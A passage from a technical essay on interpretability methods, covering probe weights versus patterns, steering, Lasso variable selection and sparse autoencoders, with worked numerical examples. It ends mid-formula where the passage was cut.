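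Yet the L2 penalty did bring the weights much closer to the pattern, which the algebra may explain. With an L2-style penalty of strength λ, the discriminant weights become proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, λI dominates Σ and the direction of the weights approaches that of Δμ, which is the pattern. A strong enough L2 penalty would therefore let researchers read the weights as a pattern. But researchers usually choose λ for predictive accuracy, as Haufe and colleagues did, and accuracy depends on cancelling noise.

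Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, thought the warning rested too much on cases with a weak signal. They added artificial signals of varying strength to real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain. False positives were unlikely to rank among the ten highest-weighted electrodes, especially when the signal was strong and widely distributed. They concluded that weights can sometimes be trusted, but it is hard to know when. A stronger signal does not always help. In the two-class example, moving the class means ten times further apart leaves the best weights at (1, 2). Their reassuring result probably depends partly on their classifiers, which penalise large weights, and on the noise in those recordings.

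Haufe and colleagues also found that weights varied more between datasets than patterns did, because weights depend on the noise. Language models show a similar difference. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its topics in half twenty times, estimated a concept's direction from each half, and compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On English text, the cosine was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for probe weights in one model, and 0.877 and 0.676 in another. On Yoruba text, neither kind of direction was stable in the first model (0.105 and −0.016).

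### What encoding and decoding models show about causes

A pattern shows that a unit and a concept are associated, but the concept may affect the unit, the unit may affect behaviour, or something else may affect both. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out how far brain data can distinguish these possibilities.

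Patterns belong to encoding models, which predict each brain feature from the experimental condition. A feature is relevant to an encoding model if it is related to the condition on its own. Probe weights belong to decoding models, which predict the condition from all the features together. A feature is relevant to a decoding model if it improves the prediction when all the others are already included.

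The conclusions also depend on whether the condition comes before or after the brain activity. In a stimulus-based experiment the condition, such as a sound, comes before, and the experimenter can randomise it. In a response-based experiment the condition, such as which hand the person moves, comes after, and the experimenter can't set it.

| Relevance of a brain feature | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
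|---|---|---|
| Relevant in encoding | An effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Irrelevant in encoding | Not an effect | Not a cause of the response |
| Relevant or irrelevant in decoding, encoding unknown | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Relevant in both | An effect | Inconclusive |
| Relevant in encoding only | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Relevant in decoding only | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
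| Irrelevant in both | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

Decoding alone doesn't establish whether a feature is an effect of the stimulus. Suppose a stimulus S and a feature X₂ both affect X₁ (S → X₁ ← X₂). X₂ helps to decode the stimulus without being an effect of it, because it accounts for some of the variation in X₁. X₂ is again a suppressor, and Weichwald and colleagues say that such a feature provides "brain state context". In the chain S → X₁ → X₂, X₂ is an effect of the stimulus but adds nothing once the decoder has X₁. Encoding is inconclusive in response-based experiments because X₁ may cause both X₂ and the response. X₂ is then related to the response without affecting it.

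The rules assume that no causal effects cancel exactly and that the researcher can detect every dependence. These assumptions are hard to satisfy with thousands of units. "Direct" and "indirect" are also relative to the features the researcher measured.

A language model's activations lie between a stimulus (the prompt) and a response (the output). If a researcher randomises a concept in the prompt and changes nothing else, the pattern shows which units the concept affects. A positive result from observation alone can't settle the response-based question of whether those units affect the output, but the researcher can settle it by changing the activations.

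### Information that the network does not use

An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the concept, because sometimes the accuracy comes from the probe's own flexibility. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a probe with 4,096 inputs perfectly fitted just 26 different magnitudes at every layer. With so many more weights than magnitudes, it could have fitted almost any 26 numbers.

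John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe predicts the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real concept, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to learn. A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels among the examples.

A control task doesn't help when the network encodes the information but its later layers don't use it. The pneumonia classifier might encode a note's date format as a by-product of processing the dates, even if its output never depends on the format. A probe for date format would then pass any control task. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, credit early work by Hewitt and Liang and by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) with showing that networks can encode properties that are irrelevant to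 their current task.

Concept removal tests more directly whether a network uses a concept. The researcher finds the directions from which a linear probe can read the concept, deletes them from the activations and runs the remaining layers. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues described a method that trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until a new probe can no longer read the concept. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used removal to show that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the network's behaviour depends on the information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) combines the two kinds of check, shuffling the probe's labels and deleting the directions that carry the answer.

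If removing the concept leaves the output unchanged, the network probably did not rely on any form of the concept that a linear probe can read. A changed output is more ambiguous, because the deleted directions may mix the concept with its correlates, like the direction that mixed the letterhead with old age.

### Probe accuracy compared with causal effect

Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, allows a more detailed comparison between how well the direction detects a concept and how much adding it changes the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures both, with 500 concepts per task. A language model grades the steered text for the presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency, so steering that ruins the text scores badly.

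Much of this research compares the weights of a logistic-regression probe with the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why they differ. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the unrelated feature, while the difference of means still points along truth. In experiments on Llama 2 models, probes based on the difference of means were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more causal influence on the output. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between weights and patterns applies here, because converting discriminant weights into a pattern gives exactly the difference of means.

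In the heartbeat example, steering with the weights changes the distractor as well as the signal. Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1. Since x₂ = d, the distractor falls by 1, and the signal, x₁ − x₂, rises by 2. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises the signal by 1 and leaves the distractor unchanged. Which push works better depends on the later layers. If they only compute x₁ − x₂, pushing along the weights changes their result the most for a push of a given size. If they also use d for something else, pushing along the weights has side effects.

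Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compared directions at an equal side effect, adjusting each push until it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They used the formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ to move gradually from probe weights to the difference of means in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, pushing along the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of pushing along the difference of means. For sentiment, it had 99% to 111% of the effect. The probes were discriminant weights computed from the formula, so trained probes may behave somewhat differently.

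Shafran and Geva measured how much of a probe's direction the rest of the network responds to. For 50 concepts in four models, they calculated how strongly the output reacts to a small push in each direction. The output reacted mainly to a few dozen directions, about 1% of the total, and these directions changed with the context. It was 90.4% more sensitive to difference-of-means directions than to random ones, but only 37.6% more sensitive to probe directions than to random ones.

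They then trained new probes confined to the 128 directions with the most influence. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. This is good evidence that ordinary probes put weight on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on the output. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference of means, which takes much less computation.

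Adding the difference of means does not always have the expected effect either. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A probe separated the two kinds perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Adding the difference of means should have made the model decline more questions about invented places, but it declined fewer and made up more answers. The direction was nearly orthogonal to the one that produces refusals (cosine −0.06). Galeone and colleagues suggest that it captured differences in how the prompts were built, which would make it a proxy.

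In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models at six strengths and corrected none of the false answers in any of the 42 settings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their probes were poor (AUC 0.58 to 0.73) and they steered at only one layer and one position. They also counted a success only when the model produced the right answer, and steering along one direction is unlikely to supply a fact that the model never learned.

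Equally accurate probes can differ in their causal effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for refusal to the activations before and after a rescaling step near the output. They were equally accurate, but one had half the causal effect of the other. The tests were small, with 30 prompts in each group.

### Probe directions that proved causal

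Logistic regression and difference-of-means sometimes find nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two in two models and reported cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion. For honesty the cosines were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lower value in the model where the two classes overlapped more. When classes overlap more, tilting the direction away from the difference of means can do more to reduce logistic regression's classification loss.

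Logistic-regression weights can also steer well even when they differ from the difference of means. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied prompts with conflicting instructions, such as a request for JSON and another for plain text. The direction that best separated the cases was a mass-mean direction of the kind Marks and Tegmark correct for covariance, so it was probably closer to a set of weights than to a pattern. Steering with it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four logistic-regression probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored 0.530. Averaging may have cancelled out what was specific to each conflict.

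Testing a causal claim requires comparing the push with others of the same size, since any large enough push changes the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction for correctness from 200 questions and steered along it on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one. The learned direction had a specific effect of at least 4 points in all six models tested.

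In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, one direction detected whether Gemma 2 2B would wrap its JSON in code-formatting marks and always stopped it from doing so, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. But they had built that direction from the model's output weights for the two competing symbols, so it was likely to change the choice between them. A direction computed from the activations was almost perpendicular to it.

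*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) applied the idea of a control task to steering. It used Yes/No verdicts to find a direction, taking the difference of means between cases where a model judged an answer correct and cases where it judged an answer incorrect. One unit of push along this direction moved the verdict by 2.39 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), compared with 0.002 for directions fitted to shuffled labels and 0.0001 for random ones. The effect fell to 1.30 when the model had to reply A for correct and B for incorrect, and to 0.46 when the letters were swapped. The direction therefore affects the judgement, but a good part of its effect on the original verdicts probably came from favouring the word "Yes".

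## When does a sparsity penalty choose a proxy over the cause?

An ordinary probe spreads its weights over thousands of units, and some of those weights only cancel noise. An obvious remedy is to limit the probe to a few variables and hope it keeps the important ones. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the hope that a probe using only a few dictionary features would be less likely to pick up minor spurious correlations. Statisticians had already studied the more general question of whether a sparse model keeps the important variables, mostly for a method called the Lasso.

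### The Lasso and the irrepresentable condition

The Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is a least-squares regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. It minimizes

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …),

where λ is the price of each unit of coefficient. The first small amount of a coefficient costs as much per unit as the last, so leaving a weak predictor at exactly zero is often cheapest. A larger λ usually leaves fewer variables in the equation.

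Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the Lasso keeps the right variables. They assumed that Y comes from a linear equation in which some variables have nonzero coefficients and the rest have coefficients of zero. If this equation is also causal, the variables with nonzero coefficients are causes of Y and the others are at best proxies.

Take one of the other variables and regress it on the causes. Give each of the resulting coefficients a plus sign if that cause raises Y and a minus sign if it lowers Y, then multiply and add them up. The irrepresentable condition requires this total to be between −1 and 1 for every variable that is not a cause. In symbols,

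|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₍₁₎)| < 1,

where C₁₁ holds the covariances among the causes, C₂₁ holds the covariances between the other variables and the causes, and sign(β₍₁₎) lists the signs of the causes' true coefficients. If the condition holds with some margin, a suitable λ gives the right set of variables with near certainty as the data grow. If it fails, no rule for choosing λ can do so, as Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, also explain.

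### A variable with no effect that enters first

Zhao and Yu's example has three variables. X₁, X₂ and e are independent with variance 1, and

X₃ = (2/3)X₁ + (2/3)X₂ + (1/3)e

Y = 2X₁ + 3X₂ + noise

X₃ has no effect on Y. Its variance is 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1, the same as each cause's, so it has no advantage of scale. But the total in the irrepresentable condition is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and the condition requires it to be below 1.

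The covariance of X₃ with Y is (2/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 3 = 3.33, compared with 2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. X₃ is the best single predictor because it combines both causes, so it enters the equation first as λ falls from a high value.

X₃ also keeps a nonzero weight at every positive λ. If we start from the true coefficients (2, 3, 0), add t > 0 to the coefficient on X₃ and subtract 2t/3 from each of the other two, the prediction changes by tX₃ − (2t/3)(X₁ + X₂) = te/3, so the average squared error rises by t²/9. The sum of the absolute coefficients changes by t − 2t/3 − 2t/3 = −t/3, which lowers the penalty by λt/3. The penalty falls by more than the error rises whenever 0 < t < 3λ, so a smaller λ reduces the weight on X₃ but never makes it zero.

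Solving the minimization for unlimited data, with the squared error averaged over observations, gives these coefficients:

| Fit | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Least squares (λ = 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Lasso, λ = 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Lasso, λ = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

At λ = 5 the model is as sparse as it can be without being empty, and its only variable has no effect.

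The result changes if the first coefficient is −2, so that Y = −2X₁ + 3X₂ + noise. Moving t units onto X₃ still subtracts 2t/3 from each of the other coefficients, but this now increases the absolute value of the coefficient of X₁. The sum of absolute coefficients changes by t + 2t/3 − 2t/3 = t, so the penalty rises. The total in the condition is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and with a suitable λ the Lasso drops X₃. The correlations among the three variables are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't check the condition from them alone. The condition also depends on which variables are causes and on the signs of their effects.

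Zhao and Yu explain that the penalty shrinks the coefficients of the causes too much, and a correlated variable then enters the model to compensate. The penalty causes this error, since least squares gives X₃ a coefficient of zero once there are enough data. When there are more observations than variables, an analyst could fit least squares and discard the small coefficients. In Zhao and Yu's large-sample simulations, the Lasso selected variables no better than this method. But least squares has no unique solution when there are more variables than observations, and a feature dictionary can easily have tens of thousands of entries.

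Meinshausen and Yu show that under weaker conditions the Lasso still keeps the important variables with high probability and gives the false ones very small coefficients. In the example, the coefficient of X₃ is 1.5λ for any λ below 4/3, so a light penalty does little harm. The danger is greater for a researcher who treats every nonzero coefficient as a discovery or uses a heavy penalty to get a short list.

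### How often the condition fails

Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes and counted how many met the condition, assuming that every cause raises Y.

| Number of variables | 1 in 8 is a cause | 1 in 4 is a cause | 1 in 2 is a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

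These matrices contain the chance correlations that would appear in p observations of p unrelated variables. With 256 variables, a typical correlation is about 0.06. Many correlations this weak can add up, so the condition can fail without any single strong proxy. The percentages show how hard the condition is to meet, but they don't estimate how often sparse probes go wrong, because the correlations between dictionary features aren't random.

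In another of their simulations, with 32 variables, 5 causes and 100 observations, the condition failed in 67 of 100 random designs. Some value of λ nearly always gave the right model when the largest total was below about 0.8, but almost no value did when it was above about 1.3.

Satisfying the condition may not be enough when data are limited. In *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, Fan, Ke and Wang (2016) simulated 100 observations of 200 variables, 10 of them causes, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The total in this design is 10ρ/(1 + 9ρ), which is always below 1 but reaches 0.91 at ρ = 0.5. As ρ rose, variables that were not causes entered the model earlier, and the Lasso recovered the right set less often. Fan and colleagues suggest estimating the common factors that make the variables move together, subtracting them from each variable, and selecting among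 the remainders while keeping the factors in the equation. This works if a few common factors account for most of the correlation.

### When the proxy has less noise or larger units

A proxy can also win because it is easier to measure. Suppose that smoking causes a lung disease, and that a study records smoking from interviews in which people misremember. It also records nicotine stains on their fingers. Let C be true smoking, with variance 1, and let

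Y = C + noise

interview answer = C + noise (variance 1)

stain score = C + noise (variance 0.25)

The best linear guess at C weights each reading in proportion to one divided by its noise variance, so the interview gets a weight of 1 and the stains get 4. The average level of smoking counts as a third reading with a weight of 1, because C varies around it with variance 1. Dividing by the total of 6 gives least-squares weights of 1/6 for the interview answer and 4/6 for the stains.

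Even without a penalty and with unlimited data, the stains get four times the weight of the interview answer, although scrubbing people's fingers would not prevent any disease. A penalty can then remove the interview answer completely. If both variables are standardized (rescaled to variance 1), the Lasso keeps only the stains for every λ between 0.77 and 1.79.

Units matter too, because the Lasso penalizes the size of a coefficient, and a variable with a larger variance can have the same effect on the prediction with a smaller coefficient. Let Y = X₁ + noise, where X₁ has variance 1, and add a proxy with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The proxy predicts Y fairly well with a coefficient of 0.09, while the coefficient of X₁ is 1. The Lasso keeps only the proxy for every λ between 0.42 and 18. If both variables are standardized first, it keeps only X₁ for every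 λ below 2.

Standardizing removes the effect of arbitrary units, but a sparsity penalty still tends to keep common features over rare ones. An on-off feature that is active on half of the inputs has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for one active on 1% of them. If both have the same effect when active, the rare feature's standardized coefficient is about a fifth as large, so the penalty is likely to remove it first.

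### Ridge regression and the elastic net

Ridge regression uses the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose two variables are exact copies and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1. If one copy gets all the weight, the penalty is 1 under both ridge and the Lasso. If the copies share the weight equally, the penalty is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under the Lasso but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 under ridge, so ridge divides the weight equally.

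When variables are near-copies of each other, the Lasso penalty is the same however their total weight is divided among them, so small accidents of the sample can determine which one the Lasso keeps. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) describes this as a well-known weakness. The Lasso tends to keep one or a few variables from a correlated group, often arbitrarily, and set the rest to zero. A coefficient of zero is therefore poor evidence that a variable has no effect.

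The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties, so it can keep correlated variables together while setting others to zero. Spreading weight across correlated variables shows the reader that there are several candidates, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the X₃ example, ridge with λ = 1 gives coefficients of 0.64, 1.14 and 1.07, so X₃ still gets more weight than X₁. With a very strong ridge penalty, the coefficients become proportional to the covariances with Y, and X₃ gets the largest one. Fan and colleagues found that correlation harmed the elastic net's selections as well.

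### The best predictors include non-causes

Even a method that always found exactly the variables needed for prediction would not return a list of causes. Suppose that age makes pneumonia more severe, pneumonia produces a shadow on a lung scan, and old scar tissue also produces a shadow. With continuous scores, all noise terms independent, and age and scarring unrelated,

pneumonia = age + noise (variance 1)

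shadow = pneumonia + scarring + noise (variance 0.25)

Subtracting the scarring from the shadow gives a reading of pneumonia with a noise variance of 0.25, while age predicts pneumonia with a noise variance of 1. The first reading deserves four times the weight of the second, so the best prediction is

0.2 × age + 0.8 × shadow − 0.8 × scarring.

Age is the only cause of pneumonia in this equation, and it has the smallest coefficient. The shadow is an effect of pneumonia, so erasing it from the scan would not help the patient. Scarring is a suppressor, like the heartbeat channel in the brain recordings.

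The Markov blanket of an outcome is the smallest set of variables that contains all the available information about it. If no common causes are missing, this set generally consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. It leaves out any cause that acts only through mediators in the set.

The same issue arises in epidemiology when researchers use the Lasso to build a molecular signature, a set of molecules that indicates an exposure such as smoking. In simulations, *Considering causality in the construction of molecular signatures of lifestyle exposures* (2026) found that the Lasso selected some non-causal features. Including many correlated non-causal features among the candidates also increased the coefficients of the causal ones, although their underlying effects stayed the same. This made the Lasso more likely to select the causal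 features, but it made their coefficients a worse guide to the size of their effects.

### Methods that reduce false selections

The adaptive Lasso, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, starts with an initial estimate of each coefficient and penalizes variables more heavily when their estimates are small. In the X₃ example, least squares puts the initial estimate for X₃ near zero, so X₃ gets a very large penalty and drops out. In the smoking example, the initial estimates are 1/6 for the interview answer and 4/6 for the stains, so the adaptive Lasso penalizes the interview answer four times as heavily. It corrects the error that the penalty caused in the X₃ example, but worsens the error that noisy measurement caused in the smoking example.

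Stability selection refits the Lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that it selects most of the time. This removes variables selected by chance, but it would not remove X₃ at λ = 1 or 2, because with enough data the Lasso would select X₃ in nearly every half. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a similar idea to choose dictionary features. It standardizes the features, fits penalized probes with between 16 and 256 of them, and ranks each feature by its median position across the fits. It combines the fits because the coefficients of any one fit are biased and depend on how many features it includes, but a feature that ranks highly in every fit may still be a proxy.

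Knockoffs limit the share of false selections. The researcher creates a fake copy of every variable without looking at the outcome. The copies must have the same pattern of correlations as the originals, so that swapping any variable with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The researcher then fits one model with both sets and computes

W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|

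for each variable. If a variable adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false selections below 10%, the researcher finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

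*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small language model. It took the 512 features with the highest average activation from a dictionary of 32,768, and tested which of them predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. With 4,096 sentences, the procedure selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

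The 10% guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, but dictionary features are zero on most inputs, so the guarantee is approximate at best. He also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. That does not follow, because knockoffs limit false selections, not missed features. He argues that the separation is real because the selected features' average score is 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores. But he used the same scores to divide the features, so a large gap was inevitable.

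Knockoffs limit false selections, meaning variables that add nothing to the prediction. X₃ is such a variable, and knockoffs would usually reject it. The nicotine stains, the lung shadow and the scarring all improve the prediction, so a perfect knockoff procedure would correctly select them. Enkhbayar acknowledges that his method finds statistical association, which need not mean causal importance, and suggests combining it with interventions.

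### Sparse probes on dictionary features

To build a sparse probe on dictionary features, researchers usually rank the features by how much their average activation differs between the two classes, keep the top k, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with methods that use the raw activations on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with the model Gemma 2 9B. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, which was a dictionary probe for only 14 tasks. Having dictionary probes as an option slightly lowered average performance on new data, and it gave no meaningful advantage when they reduced the training data, made one class rare, or corrupted some of the labels.

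The clearest evidence about proxies comes from changing the type of input. Kantamneni and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on eight tasks with altered test sets, and the dictionary probes often generalized worse. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase. It detected the English words, which are a good proxy for the meaning as long as all the text is in English.

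Another task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. One feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text more often ended in a space. This flaw was visible because the feature was easy to inspect, but Kantamneni and colleagues also found it using an ordinary logistic regression on raw activations.

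Smith and colleagues got similar results when they trained probes to recognize harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A probe on a single feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and similar new data, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where a dense probe on raw activations was nearly perfect. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

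Two things complicate this comparison. Before the test, the team used the sparse probes to help find and remove artefacts in their data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which the dense probe might otherwise have learned. Dense probes also did worse when the team trained them on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. This suggests that the dictionary had lost relevant information, and that part of the sparse probes' disadvantage comes from this loss and not from sparsity.

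Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that such experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than how well a dictionary decomposes the activations. He thinks depending on few concepts might not improve generalization even with a perfect dictionary. The X₃ example supports him, because the Lasso would still choose X₃ if X₁, X₂ and X₃ were perfectly recovered features. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to exclude some of them.

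Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three tasks. One language model labelled the top eight features, and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on altered inputs by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but did not help in the third. In the living-room task, the model ranked a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments last, but it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences. Labels may be too unreliable for this purpose, or the French test set may have had an artefact of its own.

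In most later comparisons, probes on raw activations predict better than probes on dictionary features. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained both kinds on decisions about using tools in two models with 20 and 27 billion parameters, and the raw probes did better on every measure it reported. It still uses the dictionary probes for monitoring, because people can inspect their features. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) improved dictionary probes on unfamiliar data by changing how the dictionary is trained, but raw probes remained ahead. However, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that raw probes break down on new combinations of known concepts when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

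Synthetic data let researchers compare a dictionary with the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes on the raw activations detected the true features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (1 is perfect), compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 dictionaries on the same synthetic data. Probes with 16 features were more than 99% accurate for almost all of them, but the average cosine between the dictionary's directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. So a sparse probe can be almost perfectly accurate even when its features only roughly match the true ones. Better dictionaries still tended to score higher, so the accuracy of sparse probes can help compare them.

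A feature's scale can affect whether it is selected even before the penalty applies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), Tyagi and Heimersheim note that ranking features by the raw difference in activation may favour one with large values over one that separates the classes better. They report that normalizing the features had improved Kantamneni and colleagues' probes with fewer than 32 features, and people are most likely to interpret probes that small. An L1 penalty can leave many more features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a penalized probe kept about 1,400 of 32,768 features.

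### When sparsity does pick the cause

The Lasso is most dependable when there is only one cause. The irrepresentable condition then always holds if that cause is among the candidates and measured without error, all the variables are standardized, and no other variable is a perfect copy of the cause. With several causes, Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds if the variables are uncorrelated, or if every correlation is smaller than 1/(2q − 1) by some margin, where q is the number of causes. For five causes the limit is 1/9, or about 0.11. The condition also holds if the variables form a sequence in which adjacent variables have a correlation of ρ, variables two places apart have a correlation of ρ², and so on.

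These results concern the variables in the equation for Y, so they identify causes only if that equation is causal. The candidates must include every variable that causes both Y and another candidate, and must exclude effects of Y. Each cause's effect on Y must also be large enough to detect with the available data.

A probe for pneumonia in patient notes does not meet these requirements, because nothing inside a network causes a patient's illness. At best, a selected feature represents something that does. The requirements are easier to meet when the target is the network's own output and the candidates are all the activations at one earlier layer. The researcher can record those activations exactly, none of them is an effect of the output, and everything in the input that affects the output passes through them. Strong correlations between activations can still make the Lasso select the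 wrong ones, and the output may be a nonlinear function of the activations. But here the researcher can intervene on the selected activations to test whether they affect the output.

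## How does dictionary learning favour correlates?

A sparse probe can only use the features in the dictionary. The autoencoder learned those features under its own sparsity constraint, so correlations between concepts can distort them before anyone trains a probe.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

To train an SAE, researchers run a language model on a large body of text and record the activation vector x at one layer for every token (a word or part of a word). The SAE's encoder turns each vector into a list of feature activations:

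f = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W is a matrix with one row per feature, c is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then computes the rebuilt vector x̂ from these activations, the features' directions and the constant b.

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions together to bring x̂ close to x while using few features. The L1 version minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activations. Researchers normally fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

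The TopK version keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. It has no penalty, so training minimizes little more than the squared error. A variant called BatchTopK limits the average number of active features per input across a batch. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK to train dictionaries of 65,536 features on vectors of 4,096 numbers, with an average of 128 features active at once.

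TopK avoids one known fault of the L1 penalty, which pulls every activation towards zero, including the correct ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this in a small synthetic network by keeping the same features active and refitting their activations. The activations rose by 22.5% in the L1 dictionary and hardly changed in the TopK dictionary.

Neither version takes the layers after x into account. Suppose the date format of a patient note adds a variance of 4 to the activations, but the later layers don't use it. Another signal has a variance of only 0.1 but determines the output. A feature for the date format can remove up to 4 units of average squared error, and one for the other signal can remove only 0.1, so an SAE with room for only one of them will learn the date format.

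A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features either. Bal's synthetic network stored 22 known features well in eight dimensions. A TopK dictionary with 13 active entries had an average error of 0.0003, but its directions matched only 11% of the known features. With four active entries, the error was about 34 times as large, but the dictionary matched all 22. Sparsity helped here because it ruled out many dictionaries that reconstruct the activations well from the wrong directions.

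### A fixed cue and scattered variation

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason why sparsity could favour a cue that merely accompanies reasoning. They describe the activation on a piece of reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where a and b are the strengths of the two parts. The direction v₁ stands for a cue that recurs throughout reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for whatever differs from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing or the division into steps. It is random, with a normal distribution spread evenly over k − 1 directions and an average energy (squared length) of 1. All k directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains exactly one feature for each.

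Because the directions are perpendicular, the L1 problem splits into a separate problem for each one. If h has an amount x along a direction, the SAE's best activation z minimizes (x − z)² + λ|z|. This z is x moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if |x| is less than λ/2.

Suppose the cue and the variation have equal energy (a = b = 1), with k − 1 = 100 and λ = 0.5. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75, which leaves 0.75² = 56% of its energy. The variation's energy is divided among 100 directions, so the amount along each has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the threshold of 0.25 is 2.5 standard deviations away. On a typical input, only about one of the 100 amounts exceeds the threshold, and that one also shrinks by 0.25.

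The theorem states that the expected energy recovered from the variation is at most

2b²φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

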